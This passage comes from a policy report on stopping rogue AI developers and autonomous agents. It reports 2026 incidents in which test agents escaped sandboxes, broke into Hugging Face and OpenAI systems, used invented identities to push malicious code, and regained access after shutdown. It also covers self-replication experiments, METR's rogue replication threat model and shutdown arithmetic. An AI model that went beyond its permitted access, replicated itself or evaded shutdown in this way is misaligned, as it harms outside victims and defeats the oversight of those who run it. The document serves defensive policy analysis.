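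Such cases are well known partly because the people involved are willing to talk about them, so it is hard to say how typical they are. It is also uncertain whether having a job keeps a hacker from offending. Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course*, used Dutch police and population records on 870 adults suspected of computer crimes. They compared the years in which each person was suspected of an offence with the years in which the same person was not, so fixed differences between people could not distort the result.

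People were less likely to commit both computer crimes and other crimes in years when they lived with a partner. They were also less likely to commit traditional crimes when they had a job or were in education, but there was no statistically clear difference for computer crime. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues suggest that work and study may create opportunities for computer crime as well as discourage it, since they give people skills and access to other people's systems. A security job could therefore suit someone who has decided to stop, but it could also give useful access to someone who is still offending.

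### Does the risk of punishment put others off?

Deterrence theory treats a would-be offender as someone who weighs gains against risks. In its simplest form, a person commits a crime if:

gain > p × c

Here p is the chance of punishment and c is its severity. If one attack in 1,000 leads to a five-year sentence, the expected punishment per attack is less than two days in prison. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of punishment would double this, so in theory both changes should deter equally well.

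The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on crime in general in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. Many offenders don't know what the penalty is, care little about years far in the future, or assume they will get away with it.

For computer crime that assumption is usually right. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues call the chance of getting caught extremely low. They found only 870 adult suspects in 12 years of Dutch records, while in a 2016 survey 4.9% of the Dutch population reported being hacked within a year. One hacker can have thousands of victims, so these figures don't give a detection rate, but the gap between them is very large. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022), a review of earlier research, lists a perceived low risk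 of punishment among offenders' motives, alongside money, revenge, curiosity and recognition.

Police can sometimes make the risk feel more real without catching more people. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that flooding attacks were illegal. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Ben Collier, Alice Hutchings and others found that attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on American targets continued to rise.

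The study found no consistent effect from highly publicised court cases. This fits the idea that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, because an advert reaches people just as they are about to buy an attack, and a news report about someone else's sentence usually doesn't. But the agency did not randomise who saw the adverts, so something else may have kept the number of British attacks down. The adverts may also have worked by telling teenagers that booters were illegal, which has little to do with fear of arrest and which people who run booters already know.

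Randomised experiments have found more modest effects. David Maimon and colleagues set up computers for hackers to break into and showed some of the intruders a warning banner. In results published in 2014, the banner shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once. Later experiments found that the banner did not deter intruders who had gained full control of the machine, and that a threat of legal action could make them enter more commands. These intruders may have been checking whether anyone was watching.

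### Developers driven by belief or curiosity

A developer who isn't trying to make money has less to lose than a profit-seeking criminal. Many hackers are motivated by something other than money. Crawford and Jensen studied 100 convicted hackers and found that 44 wanted money, 28 wanted status, entertainment or a place in a group, and 16 were acting for a cause. These motives sometimes overlapped and were partly inferred from press reports.

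Political belief can make a person harder to deter. In 2006 an American judge sentenced the activist Jeremy Hammond to two years in prison for hacking a conservative group's website. Five years later he hacked Stratfor, a private intelligence company, and in 2013 a judge sentenced him to ten years. Hammond described the Stratfor attack as civil disobedience. The criminologist Adam Bossler asked around 700 college students about their willingness to carry out cyberattacks for a political cause. The prospect of legal penalties made no difference to their willingness, but the disapproval of people they knew did. Few of these students were hackers, so the survey is weak evidence about people like Hammond.

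Other evidence suggests that committed people often stop. The security company LevelBlue reports that, in a study of 241 new website defacers, politically driven ones were more likely than expected to start out very active and then quit. However, only about 29 of the 241 had put a political message in their first defacement, and the study lasted a year. Middeldorp and colleagues cite research on 182 people held in the terrorist wings of two Dutch prisons between 2006 and 2020. About 5% later committed another terrorist offence, though a quarter committed some other crime. The authorities closely watch people who leave these wings, which may help keep the rate of terrorist reoffending low, but they could hardly watch everyone who downloads an AI model that way.

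Someone acting out of curiosity may not think of themselves as a criminal. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread from computer to computer across the early internet. He did not mean to damage anything, but he misjudged how fast the program would copy itself, and it brought thousands of machines to a halt. A court sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. He later became a professor at MIT and is not known to have offended again.

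Morris was a first offender who never reoffended, so by the usual measure his case is a complete success. But the threat of punishment had not stopped him the first time, because he did not expect to cause the harm a court would punish him for. A curious person who alters an open-weight model and publishes it (case B) could make the same mistake. A warning on the site where they download or upload the model might reach them in time, much as the adverts reached people looking for booters. The warning would be easy to add, but it would not stop someone who understands the danger and wants to publish anyway.

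## Could an autonomous AI be stopped once it is running?

Arresting a rogue developer doesn't switch off the computer their AI agent runs on. The Conficker malware stayed on many computers for years after its operators abandoned it, though it did very little without them. An AI agent can continue its task without its developer for as long as its server stays on and connected.

An agent could keep running after its developer is arrested, until the developer's credit with the hosting company runs out. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), puts the rent for a chip that can run a small open-weight model at $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, $10,000 of credit could keep the agent running for seven to fourteen months. A model that needs eight H100 chips would use up the same credit in two to three weeks. Police might stop the agent sooner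 if they find server addresses and passwords on the developer's computer.

Stopping the running copies doesn't get rid of the model either, because anyone who has the weights can start another copy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that authorities might still contain weights shared only within a limited group, but that this is no longer realistic once thousands of people have downloaded them. It also argues that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a group of chips that nobody monitors. This is a forecast, but it is consistent with today's largest open-weight models, which need only one well-equipped server.

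### What a running AI depends on

An agent needs chips, electricity and an internet connection, and usually accounts with online services. If it rents its chips, it also needs money. Somebody supplies each of these and can withdraw it.

| What the AI needs | Who can cut it off | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model | The AI company | A downloaded model needs no such access |
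| Rented chips | The cloud or hosting company | The company has to know which customer to cut off |
| Chips the developer owns | Police with a warrant, or the electricity supplier | Somebody has to find the building |
| Chips in a hacked machine | The machine's owner | The owner has to notice the intrusion |
| Money | Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | They cannot freeze funds held outside them or rent already paid |
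| Accounts for email, code or paid work | The companies that run those services | A new account is easy to open where checks are weak |
| An internet connection | Internet providers | The model keeps running on the disconnected machine |

Defenders can stop one copy of an autonomous AI by cutting off any one thing it needs to run. This is easiest when the AI uses a closed model, because the company that runs the model can stop every agent that uses it. If the model has been downloaded, defenders have to find each copy and then persuade or compel a supplier to cut it off.

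*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes making a running AI easier to stop through strong identity checks, or proof that a customer is human, at cloud companies, financial services and freelance-work websites. These checks would slow the AI's spread and leave a record of which accounts to close. But they would have to be nearly universal, because one careless hosting company could keep the AI running.

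No authority covers all of these suppliers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once agents have spread across many organisations, nobody can enforce a shutdown everywhere. A company might believe it had retired its agents while copies kept running unsupervised elsewhere. This failure is hypothetical, and its likelihood depends partly on whether agents can set up copies without human help.

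### Can an AI copy itself to new machines?

In 2025 Pan, Dai and colleagues found that the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target machine, as Air and colleagues report. Nobody had yet shown an agent breaking into a machine by itself and then copying itself there. That year Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covered obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. Five leading models managed many of the tasks, but they concluded that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of copying itself.

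In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole process in one go. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and install a working model there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model directing the attempt | Successful attempts | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% | 10% to 33% |
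| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 4 of 31 | 13% | 5% to 29% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% | 22% to 47% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 2% to 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 65% to 90% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 20% to 50% |

The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results show how well a leading model can set up a copy of another model.

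The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused to take part. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times out of 124, so it succeeded in 7% of all attempts. The table's higher figure is more relevant to a rogue developer, because someone who controls the weights can train the refusals away.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It set up a copy in the United States, which set up another in Finland, which set up a third in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there. When they repeated the stages many times with Qwen3.5-122B, it succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. With one attempt at each stage, about one chain in 1,000 would get through all three. An agent can usually try again, but at a 6% success rate it would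 need about 17 attempts for each new copy.

Real targets would be harder. Each test machine had a single, fairly simple weakness and no active defences, and the agent knew which machine to attack. The machine also already had suitable chips, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with the right chips is probably the main obstacle outside a laboratory, but they did not test it. *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), a paper on detecting AI that has escaped control, still held that agents could not fully replicate by themselves, but it relied on evidence from 2025. The Palisade tests show that this is no longer true for easy targets.

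Outside experts were not very alarmed. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that copying a large model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to spread this way. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. An office network administrator might well notice such a transfer, though it might look normal at a company that works with AI, where people move files like these every day.

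An agent running on a strong open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have to steal weights, but each copy would still need a server full of specialised chips. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, expects that a current large model spreading covertly would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this.

Hintze also examined whether a population of AI models could evolve, as bacteria do when they become resistant to a drug. Evolution needs inherited differences, and exact copies of a model's weights have none, so selection cannot act on them. Very small models, with at most about 1.2 million parameters, did evolve when each one wrote the program that trained its successor. It remains technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching a successor. Defenders would therefore probably face the same model on every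 machine, and what they learned from one copy would help them against the others. But each agent could change its tactics, and a developer who was still free could release a new version.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In the Palisade tests, people told the agents to break in and make copies. Some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, and some broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

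The dates in this table come mainly from a technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| June 27 | An alarm goes off, but staff decide that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
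| July 7 | Testing resumes |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's main systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19 | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 23 | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving the research model's family |
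| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

The agents acted much faster than the people responsible for them. Within 13 hours of first running commands on a Hugging Face server, they had high-level control of several groups of its machines. They ran commands on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private code collections. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's decisive alarm came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and 54 days after they first had it.

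Hugging Face did better, cutting off the agents' access on July 13, two days after they entered its main systems, according to Philipp Dubach's account of the company's timeline. According to The Record, the company did this without knowing who was behind the attack, and reported it to the police. A victim can therefore protect its own systems before anyone has identified the attacker.

That did not stop the agents themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that between July 13 and 19, agents attacked OpenAI's internal networks and gained full control of a group of research machines. On July 19, agents using a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Defenders therefore have to remove what an agent leaves behind as well as switch it off.

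OpenAI could end the attack because it owned the computers and controlled the models. It began stopping the tests on the day of the alarm but needed another ten days to find and shut down the last related version. An outside police force would first have had to find the computers.

Much of this account comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune, it asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of July 7 to 13, a period that excludes the warnings in May and June and most of the response. But the company had little reason to invent its own mistakes, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its report as evidence that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs of trouble.

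### What AISI found in its own tests

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents had also misbehaved in one of its tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, using simulated networks but with real internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs), and one used GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35 runs).

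In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but noted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented harm.

The activity began on July 25, but AISI did not discover it until an alarm on July 28. The alarm came from AISI's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents during the test. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm.

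AISI then worked with GitHub to remove the material the agents had left on other people's services and to warn users. By then, one agent had publicly posted instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents had found and followed them.

A third group of incidents occurred in tests run by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. OpenAI (2026) describes an exercise in which its model was supposed to attack a fictional website. The testers believed the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. A real website had the same name as the fictional one, so the model attacked the real one. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during Irregular's tests. Transformer also compared the summer's incidents and found that some had gone unnoticed for weeks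 or months.

### Were the agents only doing their jobs?

Each of these agents began with an assigned task in a poorly secured test. Some of OpenAI's agents then drifted from their tasks and collected login details and other access that might help the group, and agents also adopted one another's goals, but this too grew out of attempts to pass the test. Both OpenAI and AISI had turned off safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI's agents also faced tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone.

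It is also uncertain whether the agents understood that their targets were real, as AISI's evidence is mixed. Transformer points out that one agent continued after recognising that it was on the real GitHub.

For these reasons, the incidents are weak evidence that an AI in ordinary use will act against its owners, but they are much better evidence about rogue developers. A rogue developer would assign the harmful task deliberately and have no reason to keep any safeguards. If agents can break into a well-known technology company while trying to pass a test, similar agents could presumably do so when told to. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable ability soon.

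In these tests, OpenAI and AISI had complete records, wanted the agents to stop, and could end the programs themselves. Nobody had designed the agents to survive a shutdown. The hour that AISI needed is therefore close to a best case for stopping a rogue developer's agents. Both organisations might discover such agents sooner in future, because they have since promised closer monitoring, but a rogue developer's victims can monitor only their own systems.

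### How long could hidden copies survive?

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, describes a scenario in which AI agents earn or steal money, obtain chips and set up more copies of themselves in many small, hidden groups. It argues that the authorities could not practically shut all of these groups down, though its authors disagreed about how large the population of agents could become.

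A larger population of AI copies would cost more to run and be more visible. At Air and colleagues' rental prices, 1,000 copies of a small model, each on its own chip, would cost about $9 million to $18 million a year, and 10,000 copies would cost $88 million to $175 million. To pay even $88 million in rent, the 10,000 copies would have to earn more than the estimated yearly income of the ransomware group Black Basta, one of the most successful criminal groups of recent years. Payments this large pass through banks, exchanges and cloud companies, any of which might notice them.

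Agents could use hacked chips without paying for them, but these chips are expensive and their owners usually want to use them. An owner may investigate when a server suddenly slows down. This makes a strong case that a very large population of agents would be hard to hide and to keep supplied with computing power, at least while capable models need specialised chips.

This reply is much less convincing for small populations. A hundred copies would cost $2,400 to $4,800 a day, which one moderately successful fraud could cover for weeks. Their combined power use would be about that of a few dozen homes, and it would be spread over many places. METR's argument about shutdown is therefore most persuasive for groups too small to attract attention, though even a hundred agents can do a lot of damage.

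### How quickly defenders would have to work

Suppose the number of copies doubles every seven days when nobody interferes. Each day it grows by a factor of 2^(1/7), or about 1.104. If defenders remove a share x of the copies every day, the number stays the same when:

(1 − x) × 2^(1/7) = 1

Solving for x gives:

x = 1 − 2^(−1/7) ≈ 9.4%

Defenders would have to remove about 9.4% of the copies each day to hold the number steady. Removing slightly more or less than that each day would greatly change the number of copies over time.

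| Share removed each day | What happens to the number of copies |
|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 7 days |
| 5% | Doubles about every 15 days |
| 9.4% | Stays the same |
| 15% | Halves about every 11 days |

At 15% a day, it would take almost 16 weeks to get from 1,000 copies to the last one.

In terms of time, defenders have to remove half of the copies present on any day within the next seven days to hold the number steady. According to a security company cited by Air and colleagues, organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. If defenders removed half of the copies every ten days, they would remove about 6.7% a day, and the number of copies would still double every 23 days. If they matched the two days that Hugging Face needed, they would remove about 29% a day, and the number would halve roughly every three days.

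These figures assume that the copies keep multiplying at the same rate, that all of them are equally easy to find, that suitable machines never run out, and that nobody restarts the copies that defenders remove. The seven-day doubling time is only an illustration. A copy took less than an hour to make in the Palisade test, but the researchers had supplied the next target. Growth would slow as vulnerable machines became scarce. If copies occupied half of the suitable machines and this had halved their growth rate, removing 4.8% of them a day would be enough to stop further growth.

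The assumption that all copies are equally easy to find is probably the most optimistic. Defenders would find the careless and badly hidden copies first, so the share of remaining copies they removed would fall over time. A clean-up could reduce the population quickly at first but leave some copies running for months, and anyone with the weights could launch more.

### Emergency shutdown

In an emergency, the authorities would first have to find the hardware running the AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes an optimistic case in which the AI has reached only a few data centres that are easy to locate. Switching these off would be relatively simple technically. Stopping an AI that had spread to many personal computers would be much harder, and according to the paper, finding every copy might be effectively impossible.

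Switching off a large data centre could do far more harm than Microsoft's takeover of No-IP's domains did, because a large data centre serves many customers, some of which may be hospitals or banks. The operators could avoid most of this harm if they could identify the one customer running the AI, so good customer records would help in an emergency as well as in an investigation.

If the authorities could not find the hardware, they would have only much cruder measures left. In November 2025 Vermeer, a senior scientist at the American research organisation RAND, published a preliminary study of three such measures. The study was deliberately limited to measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice.

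A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, which summarises the study, reports that an American test 250 miles above the Pacific in 1962 caused a powerful pulse. Using a pulse against an AI would mean setting off nuclear weapons above other countries, and would also damage power grids, communications and medical equipment. Copies of the AI on protected machines might survive.

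Shutting down the internet would in theory stop an AI from spreading and from controlling machines remotely. But people built the internet with many cables and alternative routes so that it would keep working when parts of it failed, and disconnecting all of it might be practically impossible. A disconnected copy would also keep running, and could start spreading again as soon as the connection returned.

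The third measure is to send specialised AI tools against the rogue system. This would do the least damage if it worked, but the rogue AI might turn the tools to its own advantage. The tools would also have to run on computers whose owners had not given permission. Police faced the same problem when they replaced the Emotet malware on victims' machines, though theirs was milder because they knew exactly what their replacement file would do.

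Vox reported that all three measures had mixed chances of success and would cause significant collateral damage. No government could reasonably use the first two against an ordinary criminal who had released an AI agent, because they would do more harm than the agent. They would make sense, if ever, only against an AI that threatened a catastrophe, and even then a government would have to be sure what it was facing.

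### Who is behind the attack?

RAND also examined how officials might make such a decision. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants in an exercise that RAND ran four times played the president's most senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. At first they did not know who was responsible. In the second part, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were carrying out the attack and spreading through computer systems around the world.

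Attributing the attack was one of the participants' most important needs. They favoured completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting alone, and some were incompatible. Threatening a foreign government makes sense if it ordered the attack, but if it is also a victim, the threat could destroy the cooperation needed to shut down copies of the AI on its territory.

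The Hugging Face attack suggests that the source of an autonomous AI could realistically remain unknown for a week. Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13, but nobody connected them with OpenAI until July 20. Once the two companies compared evidence, they quickly made the connection because the same stolen login details and the same outside account appeared in both investigations. A rogue developer would not have compared evidence with Hugging Face.

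Many participants thought that the United States could not currently deal with such an attack, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. Four games are weak evidence for this, because RAND's designers decided in advance how far the agents had spread. The participants' priorities are more useful. Before a crisis, they wanted the ability to analyse AI and cyberattacks quickly, infrastructure that could withstand an attack, and a detailed response plan. Stronger infrastructure would help against a foreign state, a criminal or an AI, so governments can start on it without knowing who will attack.

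## How good would enforcement have to be?

Police can do useful work against cybercrime without stopping every criminal. If they disable a ransomware group for six months, fewer companies and hospitals lose their data in that time, even if the group later returns. In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues therefore grade interventions on their severity, scope, duration and what they signal to other criminals. On such scales, the takedown of LockBit can count as a partial success even though the group survived.

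Partial success might be worth very little against a catastrophic AI. If a single system could kill millions of people, stopping nine out of ten such systems would still end in disaster.

### Would one failure be too many?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, thinks enforcement would have to succeed every time. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance argues that companies will soon build systems that outperform the best humans at everything, that nobody knows how to control such systems, and that the likely result is human extinction. It compares four paths governments could take and accepts only one, in which countries would jointly build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. They would then probably use it to halt work on the most advanced models for a long time. If MIRI is right, arresting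 a developer after they had released such a system would achieve almost nothing.

But many harmful systems would be much weaker than that, or would do repairable damage. In *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report for the American think tank Third Way, Eoyang, Peters and colleagues describe how the SamSam ransomware knocked out a third of Atlanta's city services. The city lost police files and evidence, and recovery reportedly could have cost $17 million. The harm was serious but local, and Atlanta kept functioning. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's and AISI's tests in 2026 did even less damage.

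When harm is limited like this, the authorities can learn from a failure and do better next time, which they couldn't do if the first failure were irreversible. MIRI's most persuasive example of an irreversible failure is biological weapons, which it considers easier to make with AI than to defend against. A disease would keep spreading after police had arrested the developer and switched off the computer.

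A standard of no failures therefore makes sense for a small class of systems but is far too strict for the rest. The authorities may not know which kind of system they are dealing with until after it is released, because electricity records and chip purchases show how large a project is but not what the model can do.

### Four steps in a row

To stop a developer before the worst happens, the authorities have to notice the work, identify the person, reach that person in law and halt the system. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four succeed is:

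0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

Keeping the system halted is a fifth step, and an 80% chance of success at that step would lower the overall chance of success to 33%. To get through the first four steps 90% of the time, the authorities would need to succeed 97.4% of the time at each.

This calculation is too simple, because the steps affect one another. The correct version is:

P(notice) × P(identify | notice) × P(reach | notice, identify) × P(halt | notice, identify, reach)

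The vertical bar means "given that", so each later probability counts only the cases that got that far. If 80 of 100 developers are careless and 20 are careful, and every step works only against the careless ones, each step works against 80 developers in 100, but the authorities stop 80% of all the developers instead of 41%. If each step instead failed against a different 20 developers, the authorities would stop only 20%.

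Real cases probably contain some of both. A tip from an employee may reveal the project and the developer's name at once, which makes the second step, identifying the developer, almost automatic. But Russia shelters some people whom investigators have identified, so success at the second step doesn't guarantee success at the third.

Retrying failed steps helps a great deal. If the authorities can try each failed step once more, with the same independent 80% chance of success, each step succeeds 96% of the time and all four succeed 85% of the time. A second attempt is only this likely to succeed if something has changed, such as new evidence or a suspect's decision to travel. It also takes time, and once a developer has published a model's weights, the best chance to contain the model is gone.

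The authorities can sometimes skip steps too. An AI company can close an account without knowing who owns it, so it only has to notice the activity and stop it. If each of those two steps works 80% of the time, both work 64% of the time. The developer is still free to try again elsewhere.

### Several developers at once

There may be more than one rogue developer. If the authorities stop each attempt with probability s, and n attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

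1 − s^n

| Independent attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds if the authorities stop each with 90% probability | Probability of stopping each attempt needed to keep that chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 3 | 27% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.5% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 99.95% |

A 90% chance of stopping each attempt is quite poor if there are ten attempts and one failure is a catastrophe. At the 41% from the four-step example, at least one of the ten attempts would almost certainly succeed.

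However, developers who use the same supplier are not independent. Suppose all ten rent chips from one cloud company, which has a 90% chance of recognising what they are doing and cutting them all off. The chance that at least one succeeds drops from 65% to 10%. On average, one developer in ten still succeeds, but now either all ten succeed or none do. This is much better for the authorities if a single success would be catastrophic. If the harm is theft or fraud, the expected total is the same, but it may come all at once.

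Shared methods can help either investigators or rogue developers. If several developers alter the same open-weight model in the same way, investigators who understand one version may quickly recognise the others. But if one developer finds a way past the defences and publishes it, the others can copy it, and so can people who would never have managed it alone. People copied the Mirai malware in a similar way after its source code appeared online.

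The calculation also treats every attempt that gets through as a catastrophe. If only a share q of these would really cause one, because the rest fail, stay local or do repairable damage, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − (1 − s) × q)^n

If there are ten attempts, the authorities have a 90% chance of stopping each, and one in 20 of those that get through causes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%. The authorities would then meet the 5% target with a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, instead of the 99.5% they would need if every attempt that got through caused a catastrophe. Nobody knows q, the chance that an attempt that gets through causes a catastrophe, and it may rise as models improve, but it affects the answer as much as the quality of the policing does.

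### How often does a cyber incident lead to an arrest?

Published arrest rates are far below 90%. Eoyang and colleagues found that in 2016 state and local police made 581 arrests for hacking and the Secret Service made 251. The FBI had reported 105 and 49 in the previous two years, and they assumed it made a similar number in 2016. That gives roughly 900 arrests for 298,728 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre, a rate of 0.31%. Because only about one victim in six reports a cybercrime, they put the effective rate closer to 0.05%. American police solved about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes that year.

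The arrests and complaints don't match well, because the arrests were mostly for hacking and the complaints included many other kinds of internet crime. Eoyang and colleagues thought up to 193,700 of the complaints could describe real or attempted breaches. Counting only those would raise the rate to about 0.5%, which is still very low.

This estimate is now old, and American data don't allow a good update. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say national statistics have limited coverage of cybercrime. Two laws from 2022 require the FBI to add a cybercrime category. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* reports more than a million complaints to the FBI in 2025, and 2,590 people sentenced in federal courts between 2014 and 2021 for crimes involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web. These figures cover different years and offences, so dividing one by the other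 would be misleading.

Britain and Germany publish newer figures. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* reports that police recorded 55,576 computer misuse offences in the year to March 2025. A national bureau screens out reports without a workable lead, and only 2,202 offences went to local forces. Police brought charges for 61. The annual *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime* from the BKA, Germany's federal police, separates crimes committed inside the country from those whose offender was abroad or in an unknown location.

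| Place and period | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | Arrests per complaint | 0.31% |
| England and Wales, year to March 2024 | Charges per recorded offence | 0.36% |
| England and Wales, year to March 2025 | Charges per recorded offence | 0.11% |
| Germany, 2025, offender in the country | Cases with an identified suspect | 31.4% |
| Germany, 2025, offender abroad or in an unknown place | Cases with an identified suspect | 2.0% |

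The British figures compare one year's charges with the same year's offences, although many of the charges concern older crimes. London's data for the latest year are also incomplete, so part of the fall to 0.11% may disappear when the Home Office revises them.

The German rates are higher mainly because police there count a case as solved once they identify a suspect, even without an arrest. Cases in which nobody can locate the offender all go into the foreign group, which inflates the domestic rate. Across both groups, German police identified a suspect in about 13% of cases. The gap between 31.4% and 2.0% still fits what the extradition cases show about borders.

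Low rates also reflect a lack of staff. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports that England and Wales had an average of 448 fraud and computer misuse offences per specialist in the latest year, up from about 311 in 2020.

### Why a rogue developer's odds would differ

None of these figures gives the chance that a particular criminal gets caught. If 3,000 people had caused the 300,000 American complaints, 900 arrests could have reached 30% of those people. Meurs and colleagues studied 29 ransomware interventions, which amount to only one for every 422 published victims but hit 25 of the 134 groups, or 19%. Investigators get many chances to find a mistake when someone attacks repeatedly, but they have only one case to work on when a rogue developer quietly publishes a single model.

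Police would also try much harder to prevent a catastrophe than to recover a stolen password. Meurs and colleagues found that ransomware groups with more victims, and more large companies among them, were more likely to face an intervention. American authorities took the group REvil offline in October 2021 in response to its attack on the software company Kaseya. In England and Wales, police brought charges in 12.0% of offences involving a firearm and 7.3% of other offences, according to the Home Office. Better evidence may explain some of that difference, but the seriousness of the offence probably matters too.

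Even so, the rate for firearms offences is less than twice the rate for the others, while going from 2% to 99.5% would take a 50-fold improvement. Intelligence services might do far more against a catastrophic AI than they do against ordinary crime, but they would first need to recognise the threat. If they stepped up their efforts only after an attack, they would be too late to prevent it.

### Which measures would help most?

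The best measure depends on whether the developer trains a model from scratch (case A), alters a downloaded one (case B) or runs an existing one as an agent (case C).

| Measure | What it improves | Case it helps most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties for cloud and AI companies | Noticing and identifying | A, and C when the agent uses a paid account | Customers' privacy |
| Rewards for informants | Noticing and identifying | A | False accusations |
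| Frequent small interventions | Halting, and keeping the system halted | C, when the developer sells a service | Disruption to innocent users |
| Limits on releasing weights | Keeping dangerous models out of reach | B, and C when the agent uses a downloaded model | Open research and competition |
| Stronger defences for likely targets | Limiting the damage when enforcement fails | All three | Money and staff, especially for small organisations |

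Reporting duties could start soonest, because cloud companies already keep the billing records they would need. Under a proposal Ansari describes, these companies would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Identity checks would make the warnings more useful. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. A rogue developer would not report, so the duty has to fall on cloud companies.

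Victims could also report attacks more often. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, FBI officials cited an IBM finding that only 40% of ransomware victims involved the police in the latest year, down from 53%. If police relied on a single victim to report an attack, and each of the other three steps still worked 80% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only about 20% of the time. If there were five victims, each with an independent 40% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would report is 92%.

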